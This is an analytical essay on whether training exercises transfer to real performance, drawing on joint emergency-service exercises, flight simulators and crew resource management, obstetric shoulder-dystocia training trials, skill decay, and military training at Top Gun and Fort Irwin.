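The bond that commanders reported at the end of each exercise correlated with how well they thought they had worked together, with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The bond they reported at the start did not correlate with these ratings in either exercise. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a bond which develops through working together is linked to better cooperation. But a sense of having worked well together could equally have strengthened the bond, since people tend to feel closer to colleagues after a task that seemed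 to go well. Familiarity with the services' common rules for joint working correlated with the ratings at least as strongly, with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.55, so the commanders may have worked well together because they had learned the same procedures.

The median rating for joint working was 6.00 after both exercises, but the transcripts of the discussions were less favourable. In one group, a police officer planned a joint meeting point, assuming the ambulance service would not set one up, and did not mention any intention to ask them. In another, nobody mentioned declaring a major incident until 15 minutes into the shooting scenario, when a fire officer asked the police to do it. The duty officer in Manchester omitted this step on the night of the Arena bombing.

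The transcripts also suggest that the choice of scenario matters, because the gunman and flood scenarios each exposed a misunderstanding that the other would not have. The confusion about the word "clear" came up because there was a gunman. In the flood scenario, police officers did not understand why they shouldn't wade through three feet of water to reach the children, and the fire officers had to explain the danger.

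### Relationships from daily work

Agencies that exercise together often work together already. Kurt Schwartz, who ran the Massachusetts Emergency Management Agency, told a congressional hearing after the Boston bombing that the state had benefited from using planned events such as the marathon to practise with its command posts and emergency plans. CISA (2013), the federal agency that advises on emergency communications, quotes him in its case study of the response. According to Domestic Preparedness, a trade journal, the agencies that protect the marathon also work together on parades and the Fourth of July, and take part in a tabletop exercise. If Boston's police, fire and ambulance commanders knew each other well in April 2013, a decade of routine work at public events may explain it better than Urban Shield does.

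The police response later that week fits the relationship argument, wherever the relationships came from. Four days after the bombing, officers from many forces converged on the suburb of Watertown to hunt for the bombers. According to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for emergency medical staff, the official after-action report praised the collaboration in general but criticised the coordination of outside help in Watertown. Many officers had gone there without waiting for a request. But a gunfight at night is also harder to coordinate than a planned public event, so the main problem may not have been that the officers didn't know each other.

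How well an exercise works may also depend on existing relationships. Erik Hedlund and Aida Alvinius studied exercises between Sweden's armed forces and civilian agencies and concluded that they are more effective when they build on relationships participants already have, according to the Swedish Defence University (2025). If so, the agencies that most need an exercise, those with no links to their neighbours, would gain the least from a single one.

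Strangers can sometimes cooperate very quickly. When a gunman attacked a youth camp on the Norwegian island of Utøya on 22 July 2011, the police team on its way there needed another boat. A local man, Oddvar Hansen, and his girlfriend took four officers they had never met in their cruiser to a landing place that Hansen chose. Organisational researchers call this "swift trust", which people extend because of the task and the other person's role. It worked on Utøya partly because everyone could see what was needed. A railway controller who is asked by an unfamiliar voice to stop the trains has much less information for judging the request.

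### How long the relationships last

A working relationship no longer helps in an emergency once either person changes job. Suppose that one in five people leaves their post each year, and that departures are independent. The chance that both people are still in post after *n* years is then 0.8²ⁿ, which is 64% after one year and 26% after three. English hospitals hold live exercises every three years, so at this rate only about a quarter of the relationships their staff form in one exercise would survive until the next.

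Many of the incoming officials who attended the White House pandemic exercise in January 2017, including Tom Bossert, had left the government by the time of Covid-19. Organisations can give a successor a list of contacts but not the trust that made the previous officer's calls effective. Frequent small exercises would preserve more relationships than rare large ones, and routine joint work would preserve more still.

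### Exercises in which each service works alone

Joint exercises don't always make people work together. Carlström (2018) distinguishes three ways in which services share a task. In sequential collaboration they take turns. In parallel collaboration they work at the same time on separate jobs. In synchronous collaboration they take on parts of each other's work as the situation requires. For example, a police officer might help carry stretchers because the ambulance crew is short-staffed. People are most likely to get to know each other in synchronous work, which joint exercises are meant to practise.

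For *The 90-Second Collaboration*, Berlin and Carlström (2008) observed four exercises involving Swedish police, fire and ambulance crews and found little collaboration. Most of the collaboration they did see happened because a service had too few people. The crews preferred familiar tasks.

Observers who spent 96 hours at later Swedish exercises, held between 2007 and 2012, saw much the same thing. During a simulated fire on a car ferry, police officers went aboard and watched while an understaffed ambulance crew treated and carried the injured. One officer said the police were not used to handling casualties and feared making their injuries worse. In a simulated school fire, officers spent the exercise writing the names of pretend victims on forms that somebody threw away afterwards. While waiting, people stood with their own colleagues, and there was seldom enough time for a joint discussion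 at the end. Some experienced police officers swapped shifts to avoid taking part, so the people others most needed to meet were absent.

Berlin and Carlström (2015), in *The Three-Level Collaboration Exercise*, tried to correct this by building shortages into the scenarios so that the services had to do parts of each other's work. Participants also tried different ways of cooperating and discussed them in seminars. The 131 participants gave this kind of exercise 3.78 for learning and 3.72 for usefulness, the highest scores in the later review. The gain over the pooled averages is small and based on participants' opinions, but the design's reasoning is sound. An organiser who wants people to form relationships can choose almost any kind of emergency, but the scenario has to be one that no service can manage alone.

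Even a realistic joint exercise may not be enough to ensure coordination in a real crisis. Manchester's police, fire and ambulance services rehearsed a terrorist attack together, but a year later they failed to coordinate their response to the Manchester Arena bombing.

### What would settle the question

No study has compared agencies that exercise together with similar agencies that do not, and then recorded whom their staff contacted in a real emergency. Part of the reason is that, as Faas, Velez and colleagues (2019) point out, researchers rarely know where a disaster will happen, so they must either survey a very large area beforehand or predict the location.

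Wildfires make this easier, since the earlier study of the American north-west covered 21 large fires in about 18 months. Researchers could recruit the emergency agencies in a hundred or more high-risk counties and randomly choose which counties hold joint exercises first. The others would exercise separately for three years before starting joint exercises, so the same agencies would fight fires both without and with them. Random selection would also prevent the better-connected counties from choosing to go first. A third group of counties could bring the same people together for a day of talks and lunch, with no scenario. If they did as well as the counties that held exercises, the scenario would hardly matter, and agencies could save a good deal of money.

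Before each summer, staff would list whom they knew in other agencies. After each fire, researchers would use telephone records and radio logs to measure how soon people in different agencies first contacted each other, and whether people acted on requests or asked for confirmation. These records would miss in-person conversations, and with about seven fires per group in 18 months, the study would have to run for several years. If people who had exercised together called each other no sooner than people who had not, and asked for confirmation just as often, the relationships that matter in a fire must come mainly from something other than exercises.

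## Whether trained skills transfer: flight simulators, crew training and delivery wards

Researchers have run randomised trials of practice for narrower skills that people use often, though nobody has yet randomised wildfire counties to joint exercises. A student pilot flies the aircraft within days of practising on the ground, and a large maternity unit meets certain emergencies every week. These fields provide the best evidence that practice changes what people do in real situations, and the clearest example of training that worked in one hospital but did not show an effect across a country.

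### Hours on the ground and hours in the air

The usual measure of transfer in aviation is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which Yoon (2019) credits to the psychologist Stanley Roscoe. It gives the number of flying hours that each hour in a simulator saves. Let C be the hours that students without a simulator need in the aircraft before they are proficient, E the hours that simulator-trained students need, and S the hours those students spent in the simulator:

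transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) ÷ S

A ratio of 1 means each simulator hour replaced an hour in the air. Zero means nothing transferred, and a negative ratio means students picked up habits they had to unlearn.

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners on a private pilot course at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, alongside lessons in a light aircraft. An hour of instruction cost $16 in the trainer and $22 in the aircraft. The last column shows the cost of each group's average hours at those prices.

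| Hours in trainer | Students who passed | Average flying hours to pass | Flying hours saved per trainer hour | Saved by each additional trainer hour | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

Students who spent three hours in the trainer needed 40.26 flying hours, compared with 45.42 for students who never used it, a saving of 1.72 flying hours per trainer hour. The next four trainer hours saved only 1.64 flying hours in total, or 0.41 each. A trainer hour cost 16/22 as much as a flying hour, so it covered its cost only if it saved at least 0.73 flying hours. Povenmire and Roscoe estimated that additional trainer hours stopped covering their cost between the fourth and fifth. Students who had 11 hours in the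 trainer cost slightly more to train than students who never used it, although they needed less time in the aircraft.

How much flight time an hour in a simulator must save to break even depends heavily on price. Yoon reports that in the early 1980s an hour in a military simulator cost, on average, 5.9% as much as an hour of flight, so it paid for itself if it saved four minutes of flight.

Chance would rarely produce differences in flying hours as large as these (p = 0.0014). But Povenmire and Roscoe counted only students who passed, and the failure rate ranged from 7% in the three-hour group to 41% in the 11-hour group. If weak students dropped out of one group more than another, the averages are misleading. The researchers also estimated when each student's flying reached a fixed standard of accuracy. By this measure the savings were almost the same, but students varied so much that chance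 could explain the differences (p = 0.29).

In an earlier experiment at the same school, in 1969, 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 flying hours, compared with 7.2 in the later experiment on the same kind of measure. This difference could also be chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors were the reason. In 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors liked them. By the second experiment the machines often broke down, the instructors had lost patience, and they tended to save trainer sessions for days when the weather was too bad to fly. If this explanation is right, how much skill transfers depends on the people running the training as well as on the equipment.

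### Crew resource management

Nobody can calculate a transfer ratio for emergencies that are too dangerous to create in a real aircraft. Many fatal accidents had little to do with how well the pilots handled the controls. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades because they were absorbed in a faulty indicator light. At Tenerife in March 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off while another jet was still on the runway, although his flight engineer had asked whether it was clear. The collision killed 583 people. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear fault until the aircraft ran out of fuel. The captain had not acted on his colleagues' remarks about how little fuel was left.

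Flight Safety Australia's *Red Alert* (2006) traces civil training in crew resource management to a 1979 NASA conference. Researchers there reported that more than 60 accidents involving American jet airliners between 1968 and 1976 had included failures such as poor decisions and weak leadership.

Crew resource management teaches flight crews to share information, divide work and challenge one another's errors. The US Navy's version covers decision making, adaptability, situational awareness, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. First officers learn, for example, to raise a concern about fuel by stating the quantity and proposing to land, and to repeat the warning if the captain does not respond. Captains learn to ask for opinions and to make sure someone is flying the aircraft while the others work on a fault.

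Crews usually start in a classroom and then fly a complete simulated trip together in real time. An instructor introduces faults but does not help. Afterwards the crew discuss what they did, often while watching a video of themselves. Airlines usually repeat the training at least once a year.

In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues treat crew training as one part of an organisation's strategy for managing error. They also describe how the cultures of the profession, the airline and the country affect behaviour in the cockpit. A first officer whose airline punishes people for contradicting a captain has reason to stay silent, even if the course taught first officers to speak up.

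*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training in aviation and sorted the findings by Kirkpatrick's four levels of training evaluation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended, but Salas and colleagues concluded that nobody could determine the training's true impact without better evaluations. An update, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), covered 28 further accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees still liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether the training had improved safety.

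O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, pooled 16 studies. Trainees rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average. The training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge. By the usual convention, a large effect means the average trained person does better than about four-fifths of untrained people. This is good evidence that crews behave differently after training, but most observations of behaviour came from simulators, where crews knew they were being assessed. Salas co-wrote all three reviews, so they are not independent.

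Accident rates cannot isolate the training's effect. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal accident per million flights. It can expect five fatal accidents in ten years. If training halved the risk, it could expect two or three, but would still have about a one-in-nine chance of five or more. Combining data from many airlines gives larger numbers, but airlines adopted the training in the same years that they bought more reliable engines, better simulators and instruments that warn pilots of high ground. Safer airlines may also have adopted the training first.

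### United 232 and US Airways 1549

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago, broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and their manuals had no procedure for this. Captain Al Haynes accepted help from Dennis Fitch, a United training pilot who was travelling as a passenger. Fitch steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, while the others helped control the aircraft, talked to staff on the ground and looked for solutions. After 44 minutes they reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

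United had taught crew resource management since the early 1980s. Haynes later said that the crew would not have reached the airport without it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) regarded their cooperation as evidence of the training's value. The NTSB also had experienced pilots try to land a simulated DC-10 with the same damage. None could land it reliably, and investigators concluded that airlines could not usefully train pilots for this landing. The crew can't have been using a practised flying skill, which strengthens the case that their teamwork mattered.

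But four very experienced pilots, one of whom taught others to fly the DC-10, might have cooperated without any course. Haynes gave much of the credit to luck, since it was daylight, the weather was good and the local hospitals were changing shifts. He also credited the emergency services in Sioux City, which had rehearsed a large airliner crash two years earlier.

On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese soon after taking off from New York and lost almost all power in both engines below 3,000 feet. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

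According to the NTSB's report, US Airways taught landing on water only in the classroom, and its simulator exercise for losing both engines started at high altitude. The checklist for that failure was also written for crews with plenty of height and time, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, completed only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra generator, much earlier than the checklist specified, which kept the aircraft's electrical systems and its protection against stalling working.

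The division of work was closer to what the crew had learned. Skiles had been flying the aircraft, but Sullenberger took over because he had more experience with it. That left the checklist to Skiles, who had just finished his A320 training and knew the procedures well. NTSB investigators found that good crew resource management had helped the pilots control the aircraft and make a survivable landing. The two men had first flown together that week, but they worked well together because they had learned the same roles. We would not expect this from the argument that good teamwork depends on existing relationships. The calm water, daylight and nearby ferries also helped.

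A single accident can show that an action saved lives and that the crew had learned it, but not how often crews with the same training fail. American Airlines also had a respected programme when one of its jets flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The pilots had selected the wrong radio beacon and kept descending while they tried to work out where they were. Colombian investigators concluded that even a very good programme could not guarantee that crews would work together well under stress, when they most need to.

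### Shoulder dystocia in Bristol

Maternity units have enough emergencies for researchers to count. One is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff must free the shoulder within minutes, and pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. They can raise the mother's legs towards her chest, press above the pubic bone, turn the baby's shoulders or deliver the baby's rear arm first.

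Southmead Hospital in Bristol began mandatory training for all its maternity staff in 2000. The one-day course on emergencies in labour included 30 minutes of practice with shoulder dystocia. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training*, by Tim Draycott and colleagues (2008), compared the hospital's records for 1996–99 with those for 2001–04. The baby was injured in 9.3% of shoulder dystocias in the first period and 2.3% in the second. According to *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review of such training, the relative risk was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). Even the upper limit of that interval represents a 43% reduction in risk.

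*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2015) added a third period and counted brachial plexus injuries separately.

| | 1996–99, before training | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocias recorded | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Staff used at least one recognised manoeuvre | 46.3% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Baby had a brachial plexus injury at birth | 24 (7.4%) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.3%) |

None of the injuries in the last period lasted more than 12 months.

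The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes in care could have contributed. The hospital recorded more than twice as many shoulder dystocias in the last period as in the one before. If staff had started recording more mild cases, the injury rate per recorded case would have fallen even without better care. But the number of injuries also fell, from 24 to six and then seven, which changes in recording cannot explain. The records also show that staff were doing what the course had taught them. These results are unusually strong for a study without a control group.

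Before-and-after studies are less convincing when a hospital starts training because its results have recently worsened. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital that introduced training after doctors noticed more injuries in 2023. Shoulder dystocias that caused an injury then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries over ten months. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), and an unusually bad year would probably have been followed by a better one even without training.

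### Surgical teams in veterans' hospitals

In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues published a study of surgery in 108 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department was introducing team training based on aviation's, and 74 of the hospitals had received it. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses attended a one-day session together, then received a year of coaching by telephone. They learned to use checklists in a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it.

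Deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. They also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, which suggests the training helped.

But the department had not chosen the hospitals at random. The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups finished at 14. Hospitals with unusually high death rates tend to improve anyway, and although Neily and colleagues adjusted for the different starting points, they could not rule this out. The programme also introduced new daily procedures in every operating theatre, such as a briefing before each operation, so the study does not show how much rehearsal would achieve by itself.

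### The Scottish trial

The Bristol team turned its course into a package called PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), which other hospitals could run themselves. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reported a randomised trial of the package in 12 Scottish maternity units. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit is due to receive the course in a randomly drawn order, so researchers can compare trained units with those still waiting.

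In Bristol, the proportion of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth roughly halved, from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000 births. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10.

Among 87,204 births in Scotland, the proportion of low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% afterwards. Scores were worsening over time anyway, so the researchers adjusted for the trend. Analysing each unit by its assigned start date gave an odds ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.01). A ratio below 1 favours training, so this result is compatible with a substantial benefit or with none. But two units never ran the course, and others started earlier or later than planned. Using the actual start dates gave an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22), which suggests no benefit.

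The first analysis counts some untrained units as trained, which would understate any real effect. The second loses the protection of random assignment, because units that started early may differ from units that started late. Even so, both confidence intervals exclude an effect as large as Bristol's.

The result is more credible because it went against the interests of some of the researchers. *THISTLE*, the trial's published protocol (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues, 2017), lists the charity that runs the course among the researchers' affiliations.

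### Why Bristol's results did not spread

One explanation is that Scottish staff did not receive the same training. Lenguerrand and colleagues found that the content and realism of the courses varied widely. Collins (2021), in *Understanding the Implementation of Effective Intrapartum Training*, studied four of the units through interviews, focus groups, questionnaires and observation. Staff struggled to get time off the wards to attend, the courses relied on goodwill, and some staff feared performing badly in front of colleagues. The smaller units started earlier, and their staff already had more positive attitudes to safety. Collins had taught the course herself, so she may have been inclined to blame its delivery rather than its content.

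Money probably mattered too. English maternity units could earn a discount of 10% to 30% on their insurance contributions by meeting safety standards, but Scottish units had no such scheme. The Health Foundation, a British charity, reported during the trial that Scottish units were struggling to release staff without that indirect funding.

Scotland had also offered its own course in obstetric emergencies since 2003, so some staff in the waiting units already knew much of what PROMPT taught. The trial's outcome, low Apgar scores, was less specific than injury after shoulder dystocia, which depends heavily on what staff do in those few minutes. Babies can have low Apgar scores for many reasons that staff cannot prevent. The trial may therefore have missed improvements in the skills that transfer best.

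Bristol may have been exceptional, because its staff invented the course, taught it for years and chose to write about the results. Other studies that Collins reviewed were less favourable. A Dutch trial randomly assigned 24 obstetric departments to one day of team training or to none, and found no reduction in complications. In Oxford, injuries after shoulder dystocia increased although staff had learned the recommended manoeuvre and used it more often. But injuries fell after PROMPT began in Kansas, and seven of eight units in the Australian state of Victoria introduced it, with modest improvements in babies' condition at birth. The share of staff trained at those units ranged from less than 20% to more than 85%.

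There is therefore evidence that regular practice can prevent injuries in a unit that trains nearly everyone, but little evidence that distributing a training package will have the same effect. The developers have since tried giving units more outside help. *Exploration of affiliation models for scaling complex interventions* evaluates two such attempts, a national programme in Wales and a franchise model.

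### How quickly skills fade

Skills fade without practice, even after good training. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using, and found that the loss grew with time. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, so a typical person did worse than about 92% of trainees had done at the end of training. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. Many of the tasks came from laboratories, so the exact figure may not apply to nurses or pilots, who practise related skills every day.

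Cardiopulmonary resuscitation is a good test because a manikin can measure each chest compression. In a trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to short practice sessions at different intervals, then tested them after a year.

| Interval between sessions | Staff who performed excellent resuscitation after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
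| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice worked much better than any other schedule, but two-fifths of the people who did it still missed the standard. Good performance on a manikin also does not prove that more patients would survive.

Shoulder dystocia skills seem to last longer than chest compression skills. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* cites a study by Crofts and colleagues in which staff still managed the emergency better more than 12 months after simulation training. This is probably because staff could pass the shoulder dystocia test by remembering a few manoeuvres and carrying them out adequately, whereas compressions have to be the right depth and speed every time.

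These results imply that people need a few minutes' practice every month to maintain precise physical skills, and at least one session a year to maintain a short sequence of actions. The yearly figure is less certain because none of these studies compared it with other intervals for shoulder dystocia. English hospitals hold live exercises every three years, which is far too infrequent to maintain either kind of skill.

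### Tasks that transfer best

The strongest results come from tasks with a defined correct response, which people can repeat many times and see at once whether they have succeeded. A midwife practising on a model knows within a minute or two whether she has freed the baby's shoulder, and can try again. A student pilot sees the aircraft drift off its heading. Crew cooperation is harder to teach because observers have to judge it, and the crew may not learn until the debriefing that they ignored a useful suggestion.

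The police duty officer's job on the night of the Manchester Arena bombing was even further from those conditions. He had to decide what to do first with incomplete information, and there was no single correct sequence. One short exercise could not have given him much practice, and he might not have learned of a mistake until he read a report weeks later.

But some of the tasks in that job are as easy to define as freeing a baby's shoulder during delivery. Declaring a major incident takes one short message to each of the other emergency services. A duty officer could practise it with a two-minute scenario once a month at the start of a shift, and a colleague could point out immediately if the officer forgot to tell the ambulance service.

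## Whether a realistic opponent improves combat performance

Unlike a midwife freeing a baby's shoulder, soldiers and fighter pilots face opponents who study their habits and exploit their mistakes. But in the early 1960s, US Air Force pilots practised air combat only against colleagues flying similar aircraft. From the late 1960s the American armed forces set up schools and training centres where an opposing force imitated the enemy.

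According to *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020), Air Force officers in 1975 knew of research indicating that most combat losses happened in a pilot's first ten missions. They started Red Flag, a series of large exercises over Nevada, to give pilots the experience of those missions before a war. Army generals, including Paul Gorman, wanted the same kind of training for whole battalions.

This reasoning has a weakness, because loss rates can fall even if pilots learn nothing. If 20 in every 100 pilots had trouble seeing distant aircraft, and the enemy shot most of them down within a few missions, the loss rate would then fall because the most vulnerable pilots were gone. Ten practice missions help only if early losses come from inexperience.

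### Top Gun

Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft shot down 118 of North Vietnam's Soviet-built MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft to them. That is about two MiGs for each loss, whereas the Air Force had shot down nearly 14 for each loss in the last part of the Korean War. In July 1968, the US Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out why the ratio had fallen.

His findings, in Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), are usually known as the Ault Report. Most of it concerns missiles, maintenance and supplies. The missiles' designers had expected to fire at large bombers flying straight at high altitude, and the MiGs were small, low and turning. For the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile, Ault's team estimated how often each part of a shot worked in combat:

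0.34 (radar control system and missile) × 0.75 (motor fires) × 0.68 (crew) × 0.74 (fuse) ≈ 0.13

Crews performed their tasks correctly in 96% of practice Sparrow firings in the United States. If they had done as well in combat, the missile's success rate would have risen only from 0.13 to about 0.18, so better training could not have made it a good missile.

But training could teach pilots when to fire and which missile to choose. When experienced fighter pilots practised over an instrumented range, they took about half of their simulated shots from positions where the missile could not have hit. Ault recommended building more such ranges and opening an advanced fighter school as soon as possible.

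The Navy set up the school, soon known as Top Gun, at Miramar in California in late 1968. Instructors with combat experience flew aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and students learned to fight them. The instructors also told students to avoid the Sparrow and use the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile. Graduates then taught the rest of their squadrons what they had learned. More than 200 naval aviators had attended by mid-1972.

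American bombing of North Vietnam stopped in late 1968 and resumed on a large scale in 1972. This created a natural experiment, because the Navy and the Air Force both flew versions of the F-4 fighter against the North Vietnamese air force, but only the Navy had changed its training by then. The table uses Angevine's figures for MiGs shot down and American aircraft lost to MiGs.

| | Navy | Air Force |
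|---|---|---|
| Before the halt, from October 1967 | 9 for 6 lost (1.5 to 1) | 27 for 24 lost (1.1 to 1) |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 for 2 lost (12 to 1) | 48 for 24 lost (2 to 1) |

The Navy's earlier figures run to October 1968, but the Air Force's end in March of that year. Angevine writes that the Air Force's ratio declined, which is true only if the comparison includes the Air Force's better years before October 1967.

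The Navy's ratio is also based on only two losses, and two more would have halved it. Even so, if every fight were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the services in 1972 only about 1% of the time.

The services differed in several other ways, however:

- The Navy's newest Sidewinder scored 23 kills in 50 firings. The Air Force's new version scored four in 31 attempts, and its aircraft could not carry the Navy's.
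- Navy fighters flew in pairs, while the Air Force kept a four-aircraft formation in which only the leaders were expected to shoot.
- Radar ships in the Gulf of Tonkin warned Navy pilots about MiGs near the coast. The Air Force had no comparable warning system until late July 1972. Its ratio then improved to almost four to one, although the system often broke down.
- The Air Force sent pilots home after a year or 100 missions, so their average experience in their type of aircraft fell from over 500 hours in 1965 to 240 in mid-1968. Experienced Navy crews kept returning.

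Angevine nonetheless considers training the key difference. His best evidence is that Air Force F-4 crews, who had little motive to flatter a rival service, said in postwar interviews that training was the main reason for the Navy's better results. Navy aviators returning from a second tour said that fighting MiGs was "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good".

The choice of missile was partly a result of the training, since Top Gun instructors had told students which one to use. But the training didn't account for the quality of the Navy's Sidewinder or for the radar ships. HistoryNet credits the improvement to Top Gun "and other measures", and the figures don't support a much more specific claim. The school probably accounts for a good deal of the Navy's gain, but nobody can say how much. Comparing Top Gun graduates with other Navy crews would be fairer than comparing two services,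 though it would miss whatever the graduates taught their colleagues.

### A rotation at Fort Irwin

The Army opened its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, in 1981. GAO's *Army Training* (1986) describes how the center worked in its early years.

A visit, which the Army calls a rotation, cost a tank battalion from Georgia between $4 million and $6 million, mostly for transport. For 14 days the battalion attacked and defended, by day and by night, in about eight kinds of battle. Organisers changed the scenarios each time so that returning soldiers would face new problems. In some exercises the battalion fired live ammunition at targets.

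In some exercises, the visiting unit fought an opposing force of about 1,500 soldiers who were stationed at Fort Irwin and used the tactics of a Soviet motorised rifle regiment. The opposing force drove American vehicles altered to look Soviet. Soldiers and vehicles on both sides carried lasers and sensors, so a crew that fired at a tank knew at once whether they had hit it, and a crew whose tank was hit knew they were out of the battle. The visitors also had to repair their own vehicles, evacuate casualties and live in the field.

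Staff recorded radio messages, filmed the fighting from a mountaintop and with eight mobile cameras, and tracked vehicles by computer. There were also 126 observers.

After each battle, the people who had fought it met for an after-action review. This is a discussion, unlike an after-action report, and participants do much of the analysis themselves. An observer asks what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what they would do differently. The recordings help settle arguments. For example, a commander might insist that his scouts had found the enemy's main position when the recording shows that they drove past it. The battalion took home videotapes of the reviews, maps of its movements and an assessment of what it needed to practise.

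This solves part of the problem that made the Manchester duty officer's job hard to rehearse. A battalion commander also makes decisions that have no single correct answer, but at Fort Irwin he saw the consequences within hours and could try something else in the next battle. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from debriefing research in 2013 and found that people who held debriefings performed about 25% better on average than those who did not. None of the samples came from an army in a real battle, so the finding supports debriefing but cannot show how much it helps in war.

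### Research and audits

Jack Hiller and colleagues at the Army Research Institute found battalions that drove their tanks farther in training before a rotation did better against the opposing force. This suggests practice at home helped, although good commanders may both train their units more and fight better. The study also measured success in an exercise, not in combat.

The opposing force's own record may be better evidence that practice improves performance. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that it almost always beat visiting units in hundreds of mock battles, although the visitors had M1A1 tanks and the opposing force simulated the less advanced Soviet T-72. Its soldiers fought at Fort Irwin all year, while visitors came for two weeks. But its soldiers also knew every valley in the training area, and the lasers used to simulate gunfire may not reproduce all the advantages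 of a better tank.

Auditors mostly criticised how the Army used what it learned. The Army had told Congress that data from Fort Irwin would help it assess its units, weapons and tactics. GAO found in 1986 that the Army had spent more than $42 million running the recording system but still could not use the data for this. The system lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches, failed to record some hits, and displayed working vehicles as destroyed. Army officials hesitated to draw general conclusions from the data, and the Army cancelled a planned system for sharing it.

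GAO also reported that visiting units in 1985 had problems in many of the same areas as units in 1981. In *Army Training* (1993), GAO was still asking the Army to decide which recurring problems to fix first. Later in the decade, the Army was spending more than $1 billion a year on three such centres. GAO reported that 80% of the commanders who answered a survey said the exercises had improved their units' proficiency, but it concluded that the Army was not using the centres to their full potential.

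Problems can recur even if the training works, because soldiers and officers change posts every few years. A battalion that visited in 1985 would have had few of the people who came in 1981. The centre taught the people present well, but the Army was much worse at changing its schools, manuals and home training so that the next group arrived better prepared.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

In early 1991 an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army from Kuwait. On 26 February, Captain H. R. McMaster led nine M1A1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles through a sandstorm into a position held by the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. In about 40 minutes his crews hit 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. The battle is called 73 Easting, after a line on the map. In all, McMaster's and neighbouring units destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley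 and killed one American.

McMaster had been ordered to stop at an earlier line, 70 Easting. He later said he had radioed that he couldn't stop because his troop was still in contact with the enemy. He has credited the victory largely to hard, realistic training, in which crews practised reacting to sudden contact until they needed few instructions. Other crews reported bullets rattling off their vehicles, which shows that the Iraqis fought back. American gunnery was also excellent, and 85% of the regiment's recorded shots hit their targets.

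McMaster's regiment came from Germany, where American units trained against an opposing force at Hohenfels, a smaller version of Fort Irwin. The battle is therefore evidence about realistic training in general but not a direct test of Fort Irwin.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops to enemy action, fewer than one in 3,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes a dispute between "technocrats", who credit stealth aircraft, guided missiles and electronics, and "humanists", who think better training, skill and dedication mattered most. Biddle examined the main explanations separately and found each insufficient.

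The M1A1 tank had thermal sights that could see through the sandstorm and a gun that could destroy Iraqi tanks at long range. American Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s without these advantages, but lost fewer tanks than the Army.

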